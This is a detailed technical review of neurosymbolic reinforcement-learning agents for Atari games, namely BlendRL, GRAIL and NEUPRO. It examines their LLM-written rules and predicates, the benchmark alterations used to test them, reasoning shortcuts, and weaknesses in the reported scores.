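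The prompt for the second step specifies the format of a rule and gives five English sentences with their translations, which come from a NUDGE agent that had learned GetOut. New sentences follow for GPT-4o to translate. There are three for Kangaroo, and one of them is an instruction to go right to the ladder if the player is left of it and on the same level. The results, slightly simplified, are:

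```
up    :- on_ladder(Player, Ladder), same_floor(Player, Ladder).
right :- left_of(Player, Ladder), same_floor(Player, Ladder).
left  :- right_of(Player, Ladder), same_floor(Player, Ladder).
```

A person therefore still worked out the strategy. Shindo and colleagues present the method as a way to do without an expert who supplies rules, predicates and code. It saves someone from writing logic and Python, but the English sentences already contain the whole policy.

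An experiment with different example rules supports the reading that the examples teach the notation while the strategy comes from the sentences. Shindo and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times per game and counted a run as a success if its rules were equivalent to the original policy. Every run succeeded with the five NUDGE examples, and also with three deliberately bad ones, such as going right when an enemy is close. With one bad example, nine of ten runs succeeded in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, but only one did in Seaquest, which needs twice as many rules. With no examples, every run failed, often because GPT-4o wrote the rules in the wrong format.

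One of the examples presented as good wrongly translates being on the left of the door as `on_right(Player, Door)`, but GPT-4o did not copy the error.

### From predicate names to Python

In the third step, GPT-4o writes a valuation function for each predicate. Shindo and colleagues print several of these functions, and three of them amount to the following:

```
left_of(player, ladder)   = sigmoid(alpha < ladder_x - player_x) * detected * same_level
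on_ladder(player, ladder) = sigmoid(|player_x - ladder_x| < gamma)
close_by(player, object)  = sigmoid(distance) * detected
```

Here `detected` is 1 if the object is on the screen and 0 otherwise, so a missing ladder cannot make a rule true.

The printed code has several problems. In `left_of`, the comparison inside the sigmoid is either true (1) or false (0). The sigmoid of 1 is 0.73 and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the predicate still returns 0.5 when the player is to the right of the ladder. The comparison also has no useful gradient, which the sigmoid was meant to provide.

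`close_by` is inverted because its sigmoid rises with distance. An object at distance 0 gets 0.5 and one 5 pixels away gets 0.99, so a monkey on the far side of the screen would count as closer than one touching the player.

The agent's high scores suggest that the code that ran differed from the printed version. But nobody could find the errors in the printed code by reading the rules, because the rules contain only the predicates' names.

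The Seaquest function `full_divers` has a subtler flaw. The submarine can carry six divers, and the function applies a sigmoid to 1 divided by the number of free places. With all six on board, the division by zero gives infinity and the predicate is correctly 1, but with none on board it is still 0.54.

`left_of` also checks that the player and ladder are on the same level, although the rule has a separate `same_floor` atom. The agent multiplies the two atoms' values, so a partly satisfied floor condition lowers the score twice.

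Training adjusts the rules' weights but not the predicates' definitions. GRAIL, a later system, uses reward to refine such definitions, because unrefined ones can fail badly.

### Mixing the rules with a network

The network receives the last few frames as pixels, x, and the rules receive the object-centric state, z. Each half outputs a probability for every action, and BlendRL takes a weighted average:

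$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\, \pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid x) + (1-\beta)\, \pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid z)$$

The weight β is the network's share of the decision. It changes from one state to the next, and in Kangaroo these blending rules set it (the numbers are weights after training):

```
0.78  neural :- closeby(Player, Monkey).
0.51  neural :- closeby(Player, Coconut).
0.11  logic  :- nothing_around(Player).
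```

These rules are also translations of instructions in the prompt, which were to use the neural agent if a monkey or coconut is close and the logic agent if nothing is around.

Suppose the player is standing a little to the left of a ladder, with these soft truth values: `same_floor` 0.9, `left_of` 0.8, `right_of` 0.2 and `on_ladder` 0.3. After training, the rules for right, up and left have the weights 0.74, 0.73 and 0.72. Their scores are

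- right: 0.74 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.53
- up: 0.73 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.20
- left: 0.72 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.13

A softmax over these three scores gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28.

If no danger is nearby, `nothing_around` might be 0.95 and both `closeby` atoms 0.05. The stronger of the two neural rules then gives 0.78 × 0.05 = 0.039, and the logic rule gives 0.11 × 0.95 = 0.105. The simplest way to turn these scores into shares is to divide each by their sum, which makes β 0.27. If a monkey then walks up, `closeby(Player, Monkey)` might rise to 0.9 and `nothing_around` fall to 0.1, which makes β 0.98.

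The table shows the resulting policy if the network gives punching a probability of 0.7 in both cases and the rules give it zero.

| Action | Network | Rules | Mixed, no danger (β = 0.27) | Mixed, monkey close (β = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punch | 0.70 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Up | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Left | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The blending works as intended, but the rules have surprisingly little influence on the agent's actions. When there is no danger, going right is clearly the correct action, yet the agent chooses it only a third of the time. This is partly because the softmax flattens differences between scores below 1. The effect would be stronger in Seaquest, where the trained weights lie between 0.21 and 0.24, so a plain softmax could make one rule's action at most 1.27 times as likely as another's.

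The network, the action rules and the blending rules all train together with PPO. One risk is that training settles on whichever half improves first and β sticks near 0 or 1. Shindo and colleagues therefore add a bonus for mixing, the entropy of β:

$$R = -\beta \log \beta - (1-\beta)\log(1-\beta)$$

This is highest, at 0.69, when β is 0.5, and falls to 0.58 when β is 0.27 and 0.10 when β is 0.98. The bonus has a coefficient of only 0.01, so it encourages the agent to use both halves without forcing it to.

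A neural network can also set β, but this worked less well. The agent's average return was 186 in Kangaroo and 39.9 in Seaquest with blending rules, compared with 91.6 and 17.8 with a blending network. The network also kept β closer to 0 or 1, so one half had more influence on the agent's actions.

### Scores on the original games

Shindo and colleagues report human-normalised scores, which put random play at 0 and a human reference player at 100:

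| Game | PPO | NLRL | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 26.1 | 111.2 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 14.8 | −3.3 | −3.6 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 28.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

The comparison with NUDGE is the most informative because the NUDGE agents used the same rules as BlendRL, so the performance gap between them comes from adding the network and the blending. In Seaquest, the rules alone did worse than random play. They direct the submarine to divers and to the surface, but none of them fires a torpedo.

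Shindo and colleagues left this gap in the rules deliberately. Their prompt for the action rules doesn't mention that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo, shoot enemies in Seaquest and jump over barrels in Donkey Kong. They wanted to find out whether the network could learn what the rules lacked, and the scores suggest that it could. The prompt for the predicates does mention shooting and jumping, but no rule for either resulted.

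The comparison with PPO is much weaker evidence, because the table overstates BlendRL's advantage over a well-trained network. In Kangaroo, BlendRL's raw score was 12,619 and the PPO agent's was 790, but Blüml and colleagues trained a PPO agent that scored 13,525 in the same game. They used ten times as many training steps, so BlendRL may still learn faster.

The human reference score also varies. Shindo and colleagues use 4,425 for Seaquest, which puts BlendRL's 4,204 close to human level. Blüml and colleagues use an expert score of 42,055, which would lower BlendRL's human-normalized score from 94.7 to about 10.

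It is also unclear which version of the games the agents played. Shindo and colleagues list experimental settings that repeat the first level of Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, randomise the starting position, and remove Kangaroo's falling coconuts. If these settings applied to the main scores, comparing them with scores from the full games would be unfair.

Training on this scale was possible partly because BlendRL needs less memory than NUDGE. NUDGE's memory use grows with the number of instantiated rules multiplied by the number of atoms. BlendRL represents rules and atoms as a graph and passes values along its edges, so its memory use grows with the sum of the two numbers. This raised the number of Seaquest games that could run in parallel on one graphics processor from about 100 to more than 500.

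### Removing the enemies

Shindo and colleagues then tested the trained agents on altered games, using the tool from *HackAtari* (2024). The source code of Atari games is not public, so HackAtari changes them by overwriting values in the console's working memory while the game runs. In Pong, it reads the ball's horizontal speed from one memory cell and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, freezes the opponent's paddle by resetting it to its previous height. An agent that infers the ball's height from that paddle then makes mistakes.

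The BlendRL paper tested agents in Kangaroo and Seaquest without enemies and in Donkey Kong without barrels. Over ten runs, BlendRL's average return was 187 ± 120 in Kangaroo, 113 ± 106 in Seaquest and 263 ± 124 in Donkey Kong. The PPO agent scored zero in all three. The paper also mentions a version of Kangaroo with relocated ladders.

If the ± figures are standard deviations, ten runs are enough to show that BlendRL's averages are above zero, since the standard error in Seaquest would be about 34. But the spread in Seaquest is nearly as large as the average, so some runs must have gone badly.

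How much of its ability BlendRL kept is unclear, because the returns could be on either of two scales. If they are ordinary game points, BlendRL fell from 12,619 to 187, or 1.5% of its original score. But the comparison of blending methods also reports returns and gives 186 for Kangaroo, so Shindo and colleagues evidently used a second, smaller scale. If the returns for the altered games are on that scale too, BlendRL lost nothing.

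PPO's zeros occurred because the network had learned to earn points from enemies, and the altered games have none. In Seaquest, surfacing without divers is penalized, so the PPO agents kept shooting sharks and never refilled their oxygen, a strategy that earns nothing when there are no sharks. Under BlendRL's rules, the agent climbs ladders and collects divers whether or not enemies are present, because the rules were generated from sentences written by a person who knew the goal of the game. The test therefore compares an agent given the goal with one that had to infer it from points.

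The two agents also received different inputs. The PPO agent had only pixels, while BlendRL's rules used an object list from OCAtari, which reads objects from the emulator's memory. The rules therefore had accurate positions without BlendRL having to detect the objects in the image.

BlendRL's returns dropped considerably when Shindo and colleagues hid each object from it with a probability between 10% and 50%. The blending rules and the action rules depend on the same list of objects, so if a monkey is missing from the list, the agent follows its rules for climbing when it should be fighting.

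The evidence on ladders is weaker than the evidence on enemies, because there is only one Kangaroo result and it is unclear whether the ladders had moved in that test. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAXtari* that the positions of Kangaroo's ladders are not in the game's memory, so HackAtari cannot change them. It can switch to a different level, which may be what "relocated" means. That would still be a new layout, but it would change other things too.

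### Do object lists explain the difference?

An experiment could settle whether BlendRL benefited from its rules or only from its object list by giving a neural network the same list and testing it on the same altered games. A 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues includes networks that receive object lists, but it did not test BlendRL.

They tested agents trained on 17 ordinary Atari games on about 30 alterations, without further training. For 15 of the games, they also recruited people online and kept data from 128 of them. After practising, each person played the original game for 15 minutes and then the altered version for another 15. The table lists some average scores before and after the change. IMPALA is a neural agent with a larger network than most of the others.

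| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |

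To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play and calculate the relative change:

$$PC = \frac{(S_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (S_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|S_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both the original and the altered game. PPO scores 38.6 points above random in the original and 5.6 above it in the altered game, a change of −85%. For human players in Kangaroo, the change is +429%.

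The agents with object lists also scored zero in the two games that matter most for BlendRL, Kangaroo without dangers and Seaquest without enemies. Knowing where the ladders are does not help an agent that has never had a reason to climb them. BlendRL's advantage therefore probably came from its rules rather than its input, although the two studies trained their agents differently.

Object lists helped more in some other games. In Pong with the frozen opponent, two agents that received simplified pictures of the objects on screen scored 12, while ordinary PPO scored −15. SCoBots, a family of agents that choose actions from relations between objects, lost the least performance overall, about 20%.

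The contrast between people and agents is probably somewhat exaggerated. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 alterations because most agents did worse on them and people were not expected to. Some alterations they left out made agents score much higher. In the shooting game StarGunner, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 when the flying enemies stopped moving.

People also always played the original game first, so some of their improvement may come from practice. The sample information page for Freeway says "All cars are stopped", so some participants may have known what had changed. No agent had that advantage, though BlendRL's rules play a similar role because they also come from a person's description of the task.

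Even so, an agent that scores 13,525 in Kangaroo with monkeys present and zero without them has not learned to rescue the joey. Blüml and colleagues note that agents in this game prioritize killing enemies over the rescue, which is a reasonable response to how the game awards points.

### Ladders that can move

Delfosse and colleagues have made better tests possible by releasing JAXtari, which contains 45 Atari games rewritten in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors. Because the games are now readable code, a researcher can change almost anything in them with a few lines. In Kangaroo, for example, a researcher can move the ladders, penalise the player for punching, or replace the coconuts with larger fireballs.

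Each of these changes would test a different part of BlendRL. Moving only the ladders, with the enemies unchanged, would test whether its rules carry over to new layouts. A penalty for punching would test the network, which has learned to punch and has no rule to stop it from punching. Larger projectiles would test `closeby`, because an object's centre may still be far away when its edge hits the player.

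JAXtari can also output pixels and an object list from the same moment of play. A researcher could therefore train a network on the same list the rules use and make the comparison missing from the BlendRL experiments. Training is also much quicker. A PPO agent takes 100 million steps in about 32 minutes on average when it learns from pixels and about 8 minutes when it learns from object lists. Delfosse and colleagues say JAXtari could help evaluate methods such as BlendRL, but they tested only PPO, which lost performance on most alterations.

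The rewritten games aren't exact copies and may differ slightly from the originals in timing or collisions. A policy trained on the original games does not transfer directly to them, so BlendRL would need retraining.

To check the games, Delfosse and colleagues had one language model compile each game's mechanics from manuals and another compare them with the new code. People then played the original and new versions side by side. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo from ice blocks, and reversing the direction of an ice floe normally removes one block from the igloo. The second model found that the new code removed no block once the igloo was complete. This looked like a bug, but the original game does the same.

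### The part of a decision that the rules explain

BlendRL's rules explain only their own share of a decision, which we can calculate in the worked example. When there is no danger, the agent goes right with probability 0.33, of which the rules contribute 0.31, or 92% of the choice. When a monkey is close, it goes right with probability 0.11, and the rules account for only 8% of the choice. The action and the relevant rule are the same in both cases, but the rule explains the action well only when there is no danger.

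The blending rules are useful here because they show which states the action rules cannot explain, but their weights matter as much as their wording. In Seaquest, one blending rule gives control to the logic half when oxygen is low. Its weight after training is 0.02, while the rule that gives control to the network when an enemy is near has a weight of 0.98. If oxygen is low and there is even a distant enemy, the network would still mostly control whether the submarine surfaces, unless the submarine is also full of divers.

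The network's share also grows as the agent improves. Seaquest adds more enemies as the score rises, so a better agent spends more time in states where the network is in control. Shindo and colleagues observed this shift during training. They also report that in a trained Seaquest agent, the logic half mostly performed reactive actions such as firing. This is puzzling, because none of the printed rules is about firing. Either the description has the two halves reversed or the logic half does something not described in its printed rules.

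BlendRL produces importance maps for the neural part of its policy, highlighting the pixels that influence it. Shindo and colleagues found these maps informative when the network was in control and very noisy when it was not. Even a clear map can fail to reveal that the network relies on a shortcut, as happened in Pong.

BlendRL can also have a language model explain an action in plain English. The prompt contains a description of the game, the facts that influenced the logic half and the action the agent took, but not β. If the network moved the agent right for a reason unrelated to the ladder, the language model would still write that the agent went right to reach the ladder.

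## GRAIL: learning what "left of" means from reward

BlendRL's training doesn't change the meaning of `left_of`, so someone has to write a separate definition for each game. The definition requires both objects to be on the same platform in Kangaroo, ignores height in Seaquest and depends on the next flags in Skiing. Some definitions are hard to write even for a person who knows the game. Rößler (2025), in *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of being close to a missile, which depends on the missile's speed, size and path. Another is being on a ladder, because without the game's source code, one can only find out by trial and error exactly where the kangaroo can start climbing.

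In a master's thesis, Rößler developed a system that learns such definitions, and Shindo and colleagues, including Rößler, published it in April 2026 as GRAIL (Grounding Relational Agents through Interactive Learning). GRAIL keeps BlendRL's mixture of rules and a neural network but replaces the fixed code behind each spatial predicate with a small network that learns from reward.

### A network with two inputs

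Each spatial predicate p has its own network, which computes a soft truth value from the offset between the player and one other object:

$$\text{truth value} = v_p(d_x, d_y), \qquad d_x = \frac{x_{\text{player}} - x_{\text{object}}}{W}, \quad d_y = \frac{y_{\text{player}} - y_{\text{object}}}{H}$$

Here W and H are the screen's width and height, so both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The truth value lies between 0 and 1. The network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and about 2,300 parameters. Kangaroo's screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, so if the player is 22 pixels left of a ladder and 6 pixels lower, the inputs are −0.14 and 0.03.

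The output depends only on the offset, so it is the same wherever the pair is on the screen. This suits a relation like "left of", but the network gets no information about platforms, so it has to infer "on the same platform" from the vertical offset. It also doesn't receive the objects' sizes, and Rößler points out that ladders of different heights would need a richer input.

In Skiing, Shindo and colleagues define "left of the flags" relative to the midpoint between two flags, but a function of one offset cannot compute that midpoint. Their rule for going straight works around this by requiring the skier to be right of one flag and left of another.

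Reward trains the predicates through the rules. If going right turns out better than expected, training raises the score of the rule for going right, which it can only do by raising the value of `left_of_ladder` for at least one ladder.

### Which ladder gets the credit

Kangaroo has three ladders, and the rule for going right applies if the player is left of any of them. GRAIL combines the ladders' values with the same smooth maximum as BlendRL, with γ at 0.01. Suppose an untrained predicate gives the ladders values of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48. The second ladder receives 87% of the gradient, even if it is two floors away from the player, and the update widens the gap between its value and the others.

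In this way, reward alone can swap "left" and "right". Suppose the player is on the top floor and should go right to the ladder there, while a ladder one floor down is to the player's left. If `left_of_ladder` happens to be higher for the lower ladder, reward will train the predicate to be true of ladders on the left. The agent still goes right, so its return doesn't reveal the error.

In scenes with a single ladder, a systematic swap would lower the agent's reward, because the rule's head is fixed and the swapped predicate would send the agent away from the only ladder. Shindo and colleagues' claim that nothing in the learning process rules out such a swap is therefore too strong for these scenes. The danger comes from scenes with several objects of the same type.

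Rößler works through an example with three states. Each pair of numbers is the player's offset from a ladder in pixels.

| State | Ladder 1 | Ladder 2 | Ladder 3 | On a ladder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 100) | (100, 50) | (0, 0) | yes |
| B | (−100, 150) | (0, 100) | (−100, 50) | no |
| C | (100, 50) | (200, 0) | (100, −50) | no |

If climbing is rewarded in state A, "on a ladder" could mean any of the three offsets. State B rules out (0, 100) and state C rules out (100, 50), which leaves (0, 0). The agent can therefore find the right meaning if it visits enough contrasting states and the reward is clear in each.

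Kangaroo offers few contrasts to learn from because the ladders never move and the player keeps to a handful of platforms. In Seaquest, the submarine moves freely and the number of divers changes, so a predicate's intended meaning is often harder to confuse with another. Rößler suggests that this is why training on reward alone produced mostly sensible predicates in Seaquest but failed in all three Kangaroo runs. In those runs, `on_ladder` came to pick out a ladder two floors above the player, or one on the next floor up at the other side of the screen. The agents still reached the joey if they started on the upper floor or, in one case, the middle floor. Wrong meanings that produce right answers are called reasoning shortcuts, and Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) give an introduction to them in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

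### Pulling predicates toward a language model's version

GRAIL addresses this with a second training signal that applies directly to the predicates. Before training, GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet writes a short Python function, called a proxy, for each predicate. The paper's example for `left_of_ladder` returns 1 if the player is to the left of the ladder and at most 8 pixels above or below it, and 0 otherwise.

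The prompts contain a good deal about the game, although Shindo and colleagues describe the proxies as generic. Rößler's template includes the sizes of the screen, the player and the ladders, and the fact that ladders lead to the platform above. A person also still writes the purpose of each predicate into the template, which for `left_of_ladder` is to go right to reach the ladder.

During training, GRAIL compares each learned predicate with its proxy on a 49 × 49 grid of offsets, evenly spaced from −0.96 to 0.96 in both directions. The concept-alignment loss is the average disagreement, measured by binary cross-entropy:

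$$L_{CA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \frac{1}{49^2} \sum_{r,c} \left[ -\hat v_{r,c} \log v_{r,c} - (1 - \hat v_{r,c}) \log (1 - v_{r,c}) \right]$$

P is the set of predicates to align, $\hat v_{r,c}$ is the proxy's value in row r and column c of the grid, and $v_{r,c}$ is the learned predicate's value there. If the proxy's value is 1, a learned value of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a learned value of 0.1 adds 2.30. A predicate that swaps left and right incurs the larger penalty on both sides of the grid.

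GRAIL adds this to BlendRL's training objective with a weight that can shrink over time:

$$L = L_{BlendRL} + \left(1 - a\,\frac{t}{T}\right) c\, L_{CA}$$

The coefficient c sets the strength of the alignment, t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. If the annealing factor a is 1 and c is 0.3, the weight falls from 0.3 to 0.15 halfway through training and reaches 0 at the end. If a is 0, the weight stays at 0.3. With annealing, the proxy helps direct credit to the right ladder early on, and reward can later correct the proxy's mistakes.

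The grid is a crude way to compare meanings. Its rows are 8.4 pixels apart in Kangaroo, so the 8-pixel band in the printed proxy covers a single row. The proxy is therefore true at only 24 of the 2,401 points, and a predicate that is always false would agree with it at 99% of them. The grid also counts all points equally, including offsets that never occur in play. Rößler suggests comparing the two functions on states that the agent visits.

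### Two stages of training

BlendRL trains all its parts together, which works because its predicates already have a meaning. In GRAIL, the agent cannot learn which rules are useful until their predicates have a meaning, but the predicates get their reward signal only through the rules. A neural network that can choose the same actions makes this circular dependency worse, since a good result could be due to either the network or the rules. The agent might also learn to ignore the rules before they become useful.

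Shindo and colleagues therefore split the training. In the first stage, which lasts 10 million steps, they switch off the neural network and fix the weights of the rules. They also use HackAtari to remove all enemies, because no rule deals with punching or shooting. The agent gets reward only for the main goal, which is reaching the joey in Kangaroo and rescuing six divers in Seaquest.

In the second stage, GRAIL freezes the predicates in the action rules, brings back the enemies, and trains the neural network and the blending rules from scratch for 60 million steps. It also learns the predicates in the blending rules, such as `close_by_monkey`. Completing a level now earns 20 points, and any other reward in the game earns 1.

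The split requires removing the dangers from the environment. This is easy in Atari games, but Rößler notes that it may be impossible in the real world.

### Returns without enemies

The table lists returns after the first stage, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. Skiing scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
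|---|---|---|---|
| Neural PPO | 1,045 ± 577 | 453 ± 93 | −5,492 ± 2,496 |
| Expert predicates | 3,683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 | – |
| GPT-4o's proxies, unrefined | 1,112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 | −5,171 ± 124 |
| Claude's proxies, unrefined | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 | −5,388 ± 60 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 | −5,086 ± 128 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 | −5,253 ± 95 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 | −5,021 ± 22 |

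The results on Kangaroo are the best evidence for GRAIL. With reward alone or the proxies alone, the agent scored no higher than 1,300, but with both it came within 4% of the score achieved with expert predicates. Both GRAIL agents rescued the joey 2.00 times per episode, as often as the agent with expert predicates, while the agents with unrefined proxies rescued it 0.63 and 0.51 times.

The alignment loss made little difference in the other two games, Seaquest and Skiing, where the agent that learned from reward alone scored between the two GRAIL agents. This fits Rößler's explanation for Seaquest, but it also means that the language model was clearly necessary in only one of the three games.

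The Skiing results do little to distinguish the methods. All the rule-based agents scored within 370 points of each other, and the PPO runs varied too much for a useful comparison. The rules themselves may limit the agents' scores. The printed program turns the skier right only if the skier already faces left, so it has no rule for a skier who faces straight down and is left of every flag, and better predicates cannot add one.

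The row for expert predicates is also less reliable than it looks. Shindo and colleagues attribute these predicates to human experts and the scores to the BlendRL paper, but in that paper Shindo and colleagues presented GPT-4o as the source of the predicates' code. Rößler reports the same GRAIL returns but an expert score of 863 in Seaquest, not 983. GRAIL with Claude beats the expert predicates by 14% if their score is 863, but only matches them if it is 983.

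### What the predicates learned

The predicates have just two inputs, so a heat map can show everything they compute. In Kangaroo, GPT-4o's `left_of_ladder` covered nearly the full width of each floor but too little of its height. Claude's version covered the height but stopped at a certain distance from the ladder. In the best run, GRAIL corrected both faults and learned bands that matched the platforms. In Skiing, GRAIL with Claude learned that "left of a flag" includes an area above the flag, where a skier coming downhill still has time to turn.

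The Seaquest agent trained with Claude's proxies learned values for `left_of_diver` and `higher_than_diver` that were generally lower than those for `right_of_diver` and `deeper_than_diver`. An agent between two divers therefore tended to go left or up instead of hesitating, and it completed about 15% more rescues than the expert version in Rößler's comparison. Rößler doubts that the agent learned this asymmetry from reward, since Claude's proxy for `left_of_diver` already had low values.

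Whatever its origin, this is a preference between actions, so we would expect to find it in the rule weights. Those weights were fixed, so the preference could only appear in the predicates. A low value for `left_of_diver` therefore does not mean that the submarine is barely to the left of the diver.

### High returns without rescues

When the enemies were back and the neural network was on, the agents with the highest returns were no longer the ones that achieved the most goals. The spreads come from Rößler, who reports none for BlendRL.

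| Agent | Kangaroo return | Kangaroo goals | Seaquest return | Seaquest goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural PPO | 2,589 ± 82 | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 2,216 ± 1,210 | 0 |
| BlendRL | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 4,993 ± 4,619 | 0.66 ± 0.21 | 334 ± 54 | 1.05 ± 0.66 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 8,155 ± 4,615 | 0.79 ± 0.19 | 868 ± 447 | 0.87 ± 0.98 |

GRAIL's lead in Kangaroo returns is weak evidence because it is smaller than the standard error of GRAIL's average over three runs. The gap in how often the agents reached the goal is much clearer. BlendRL reached the joey more than four times as often as either GRAIL agent, and the GRAIL agents did hardly better than a network without rules.

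Rößler's explanation is that the GRAIL agents walked to the far right of the screen, waited for monkeys to climb down and punched them. The blending rules gave the neural network control almost all the time, with a weight of 1.00 on the rule for nearby monkeys and 0.01 on the rule that favours logic when nothing is around. With no monkeys on the screen, the network still had about half the control.

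The reward makes this strategy attractive. A rescue earns 20 times the reward of a punch, but GRAIL uses a discount factor of 0.99, so a rescue 300 steps away is worth about as much as one punch now.

The learned `close_by_monkey` predicate fitted this strategy because it was also true of a monkey one floor above the player, where the monkey cannot attack yet. Both language models' proxies and BlendRL's function required the monkey to be on the same floor, so training on reward moved the predicate away from a meaning that was already correct.

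In Seaquest, GRAIL was the only system that completed any rescues, and Shindo and colleagues attribute this to its learned concepts. Rößler, discussing the same experiments, considers the rules' contribution to the rescues rather insignificant. The learned `close_by_enemy` covered almost the whole screen, which kept the neural network in control. Shindo and colleagues describe this wide coverage as a sensible adjustment to enemies that enter from both sides.

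Rößler's interpretation fits the weights better. The blending rule that gives the network control near an enemy had a weight of 1.00, while the rules that favour logic had weights between 0.02 and 0.24. His interpretation doesn't explain the rescues, but there were only about one per episode, compared with more than 20 when there were no enemies.

### Moving away from the proxies

In the first stage of Kangaroo, every rise in goals coincided with a rise in the alignment loss, which measures how far the predicates have moved from Claude's proxies. The proxies had to change for the agents to improve, since they scored only 910 on their own. But the loss can rise whether a predicate moves toward the game's real platforms or toward the wrong ladder.

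In Rößler's experiments without annealing, predicates became tied to the wrong ladders when c was 0.1 or less and stayed too close to Claude's proxies when c was 1.0. The best value was 0.3. With annealing, c = 1.0 also worked, and at 0.3 the agents learned faster. Strong guidance that fades is therefore the safer choice, at least in this game.

Shindo and colleagues tried four values of c and reported the best, so their results slightly overstate GRAIL's performance. Choosing c would also be harder in a game where nobody knows what the predicates should look like, because a policy with a misaligned predicate can still get a reasonable return.

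Shindo and colleagues show several examples from Kangaroo. One version of `left_of_ladder` and one of `right_of_ladder` are true when the player is near an unrelated ladder on another platform. Two versions of `on_ladder` are biased toward the top platform even when the ladder in question is lower down. They suspect that the large reward for reaching the top caused this bias.

Another condition in the rule could hide such errors. The Kangaroo program that Shindo and colleagues print requires both `left_of_ladder` and `same_level_ladder`. If `same_level_ladder` worked correctly, it would rule out a false match on another platform. Rößler's program has no such condition, and the identical GRAIL returns suggest that its shorter rules produced them.

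### What a rule explains after its predicate has drifted

Suppose an agent on the top platform goes right because of the rule "go right if left of a ladder". If `left_of_ladder` has learned to respond to a ladder two floors down, the rule still predicts the action correctly but gives the wrong reason for it. A reader would expect the agent to stop going right if someone removed the ladder on the top platform, but the action actually depends on the lower ladder.

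So a full explanation includes both the printed rule and the heat map. This is manageable for GRAIL because a person can plot each predicate and compare the plot with the predicate's name. A relation between three objects, such as "in between", would have four inputs, too many to show in a single picture. A grid of the same resolution would grow from 2,401 points to about 5.8 million.

An anonymous reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence questioned how much GRAIL learns by itself, arguing that it calibrates predicates whose meanings are supplied from outside. People or language models provide the list of predicates and the rules that use them, and the proxies tie each name to its ordinary meaning. The reviewer proposed assigning the proxies to the wrong predicates to test how much of the error training on reward could correct. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that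 a badly wrong proxy could mislead early training, and leave corrupted proxies to future work.

The objection is fair, but the Seaquest results suggest that the rules matter more than the proxies. Reward alone was enough to learn sensible predicates in that game, because each rule's action limits what its conditions can usefully mean. Removing the alignment loss leaves the rules unchanged, so it does not test their contribution. GRAIL also relies on OCAtari for its object lists and on fixed code for non-positional predicates such as `oxygen_low`.

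Shindo and colleagues tested GRAIL only in the layouts it trained on. If a ladder moved, a correct `left_of_ladder` should still work, because it depends only on the offset between the player and that ladder. A predicate that relies on a ladder two floors down would fail once the distance between the two ladders changed. Both predicates can earn the same return in the original layout, so a test with relocated ladders would reveal errors that don't show up in the original scores.

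## NEUPRO and neurosymbolic world models: learning predicates through fixed rules

GRAIL's success in Seaquest with reward alone suggests a way to reduce labelling. A person writes the rules and labels only their conclusions, and the model learns the predicates during training. Three systems from 2026 take this approach, one to check robot scenes for danger and two to plan inside a simulator. How well this works depends on whether the conclusions contain enough information to determine what each predicate means.

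### Safety rules for a robot

*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUPRO, which judges from a camera image whether the scene breaks a safety rule. NEUPRO does not choose actions, so it is not a policy. A robot's controller could use its judgments, but Ye and colleagues tested only the judgments.

Experts write the rules, since Ye and colleagues think the institution responsible for a robot should decide what counts as safe. One of their examples amounts to:

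```
unsafe :- holding(Robot, Scissors), close(Scissors, Person).
```

Grounding DINO, a pretrained object detector, extracts features for the objects in the image. NEUPRO keeps the objects whose types occur in a rule, and a small network turns their features into a soft truth value for each atom, such as 0.81 for `holding(robot, scissors)`. If a rule negates an atom, NEUPRO replaces its value x with 1 − x. It then multiplies the values of the atoms in each rule body and combines the products from different instantiations with the same smooth maximum that BlendRL uses.

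NEUPRO does these calculations on a sparse graph, which it rebuilds for each batch of images. The graph includes only the rules that apply to those images, with a node for each atom, each instantiated rule body and each rule's result. The usual alternative is a large table with room for every combination. With 102 rules, the graph gave the same accuracy as a table-based version, trained 9.1 times faster and used 14.3 times less memory at its peak.

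During training, NEUPRO uses binary cross-entropy to compare each rule's result with a label for the whole rule, so nobody has to label whether the robot is holding scissors. Ye and colleagues use the label 1 for scenes that satisfy the safety requirement, but their scissors rule is true when the scene is unsafe. In the calculations below, 1 means that the rule's body is true.

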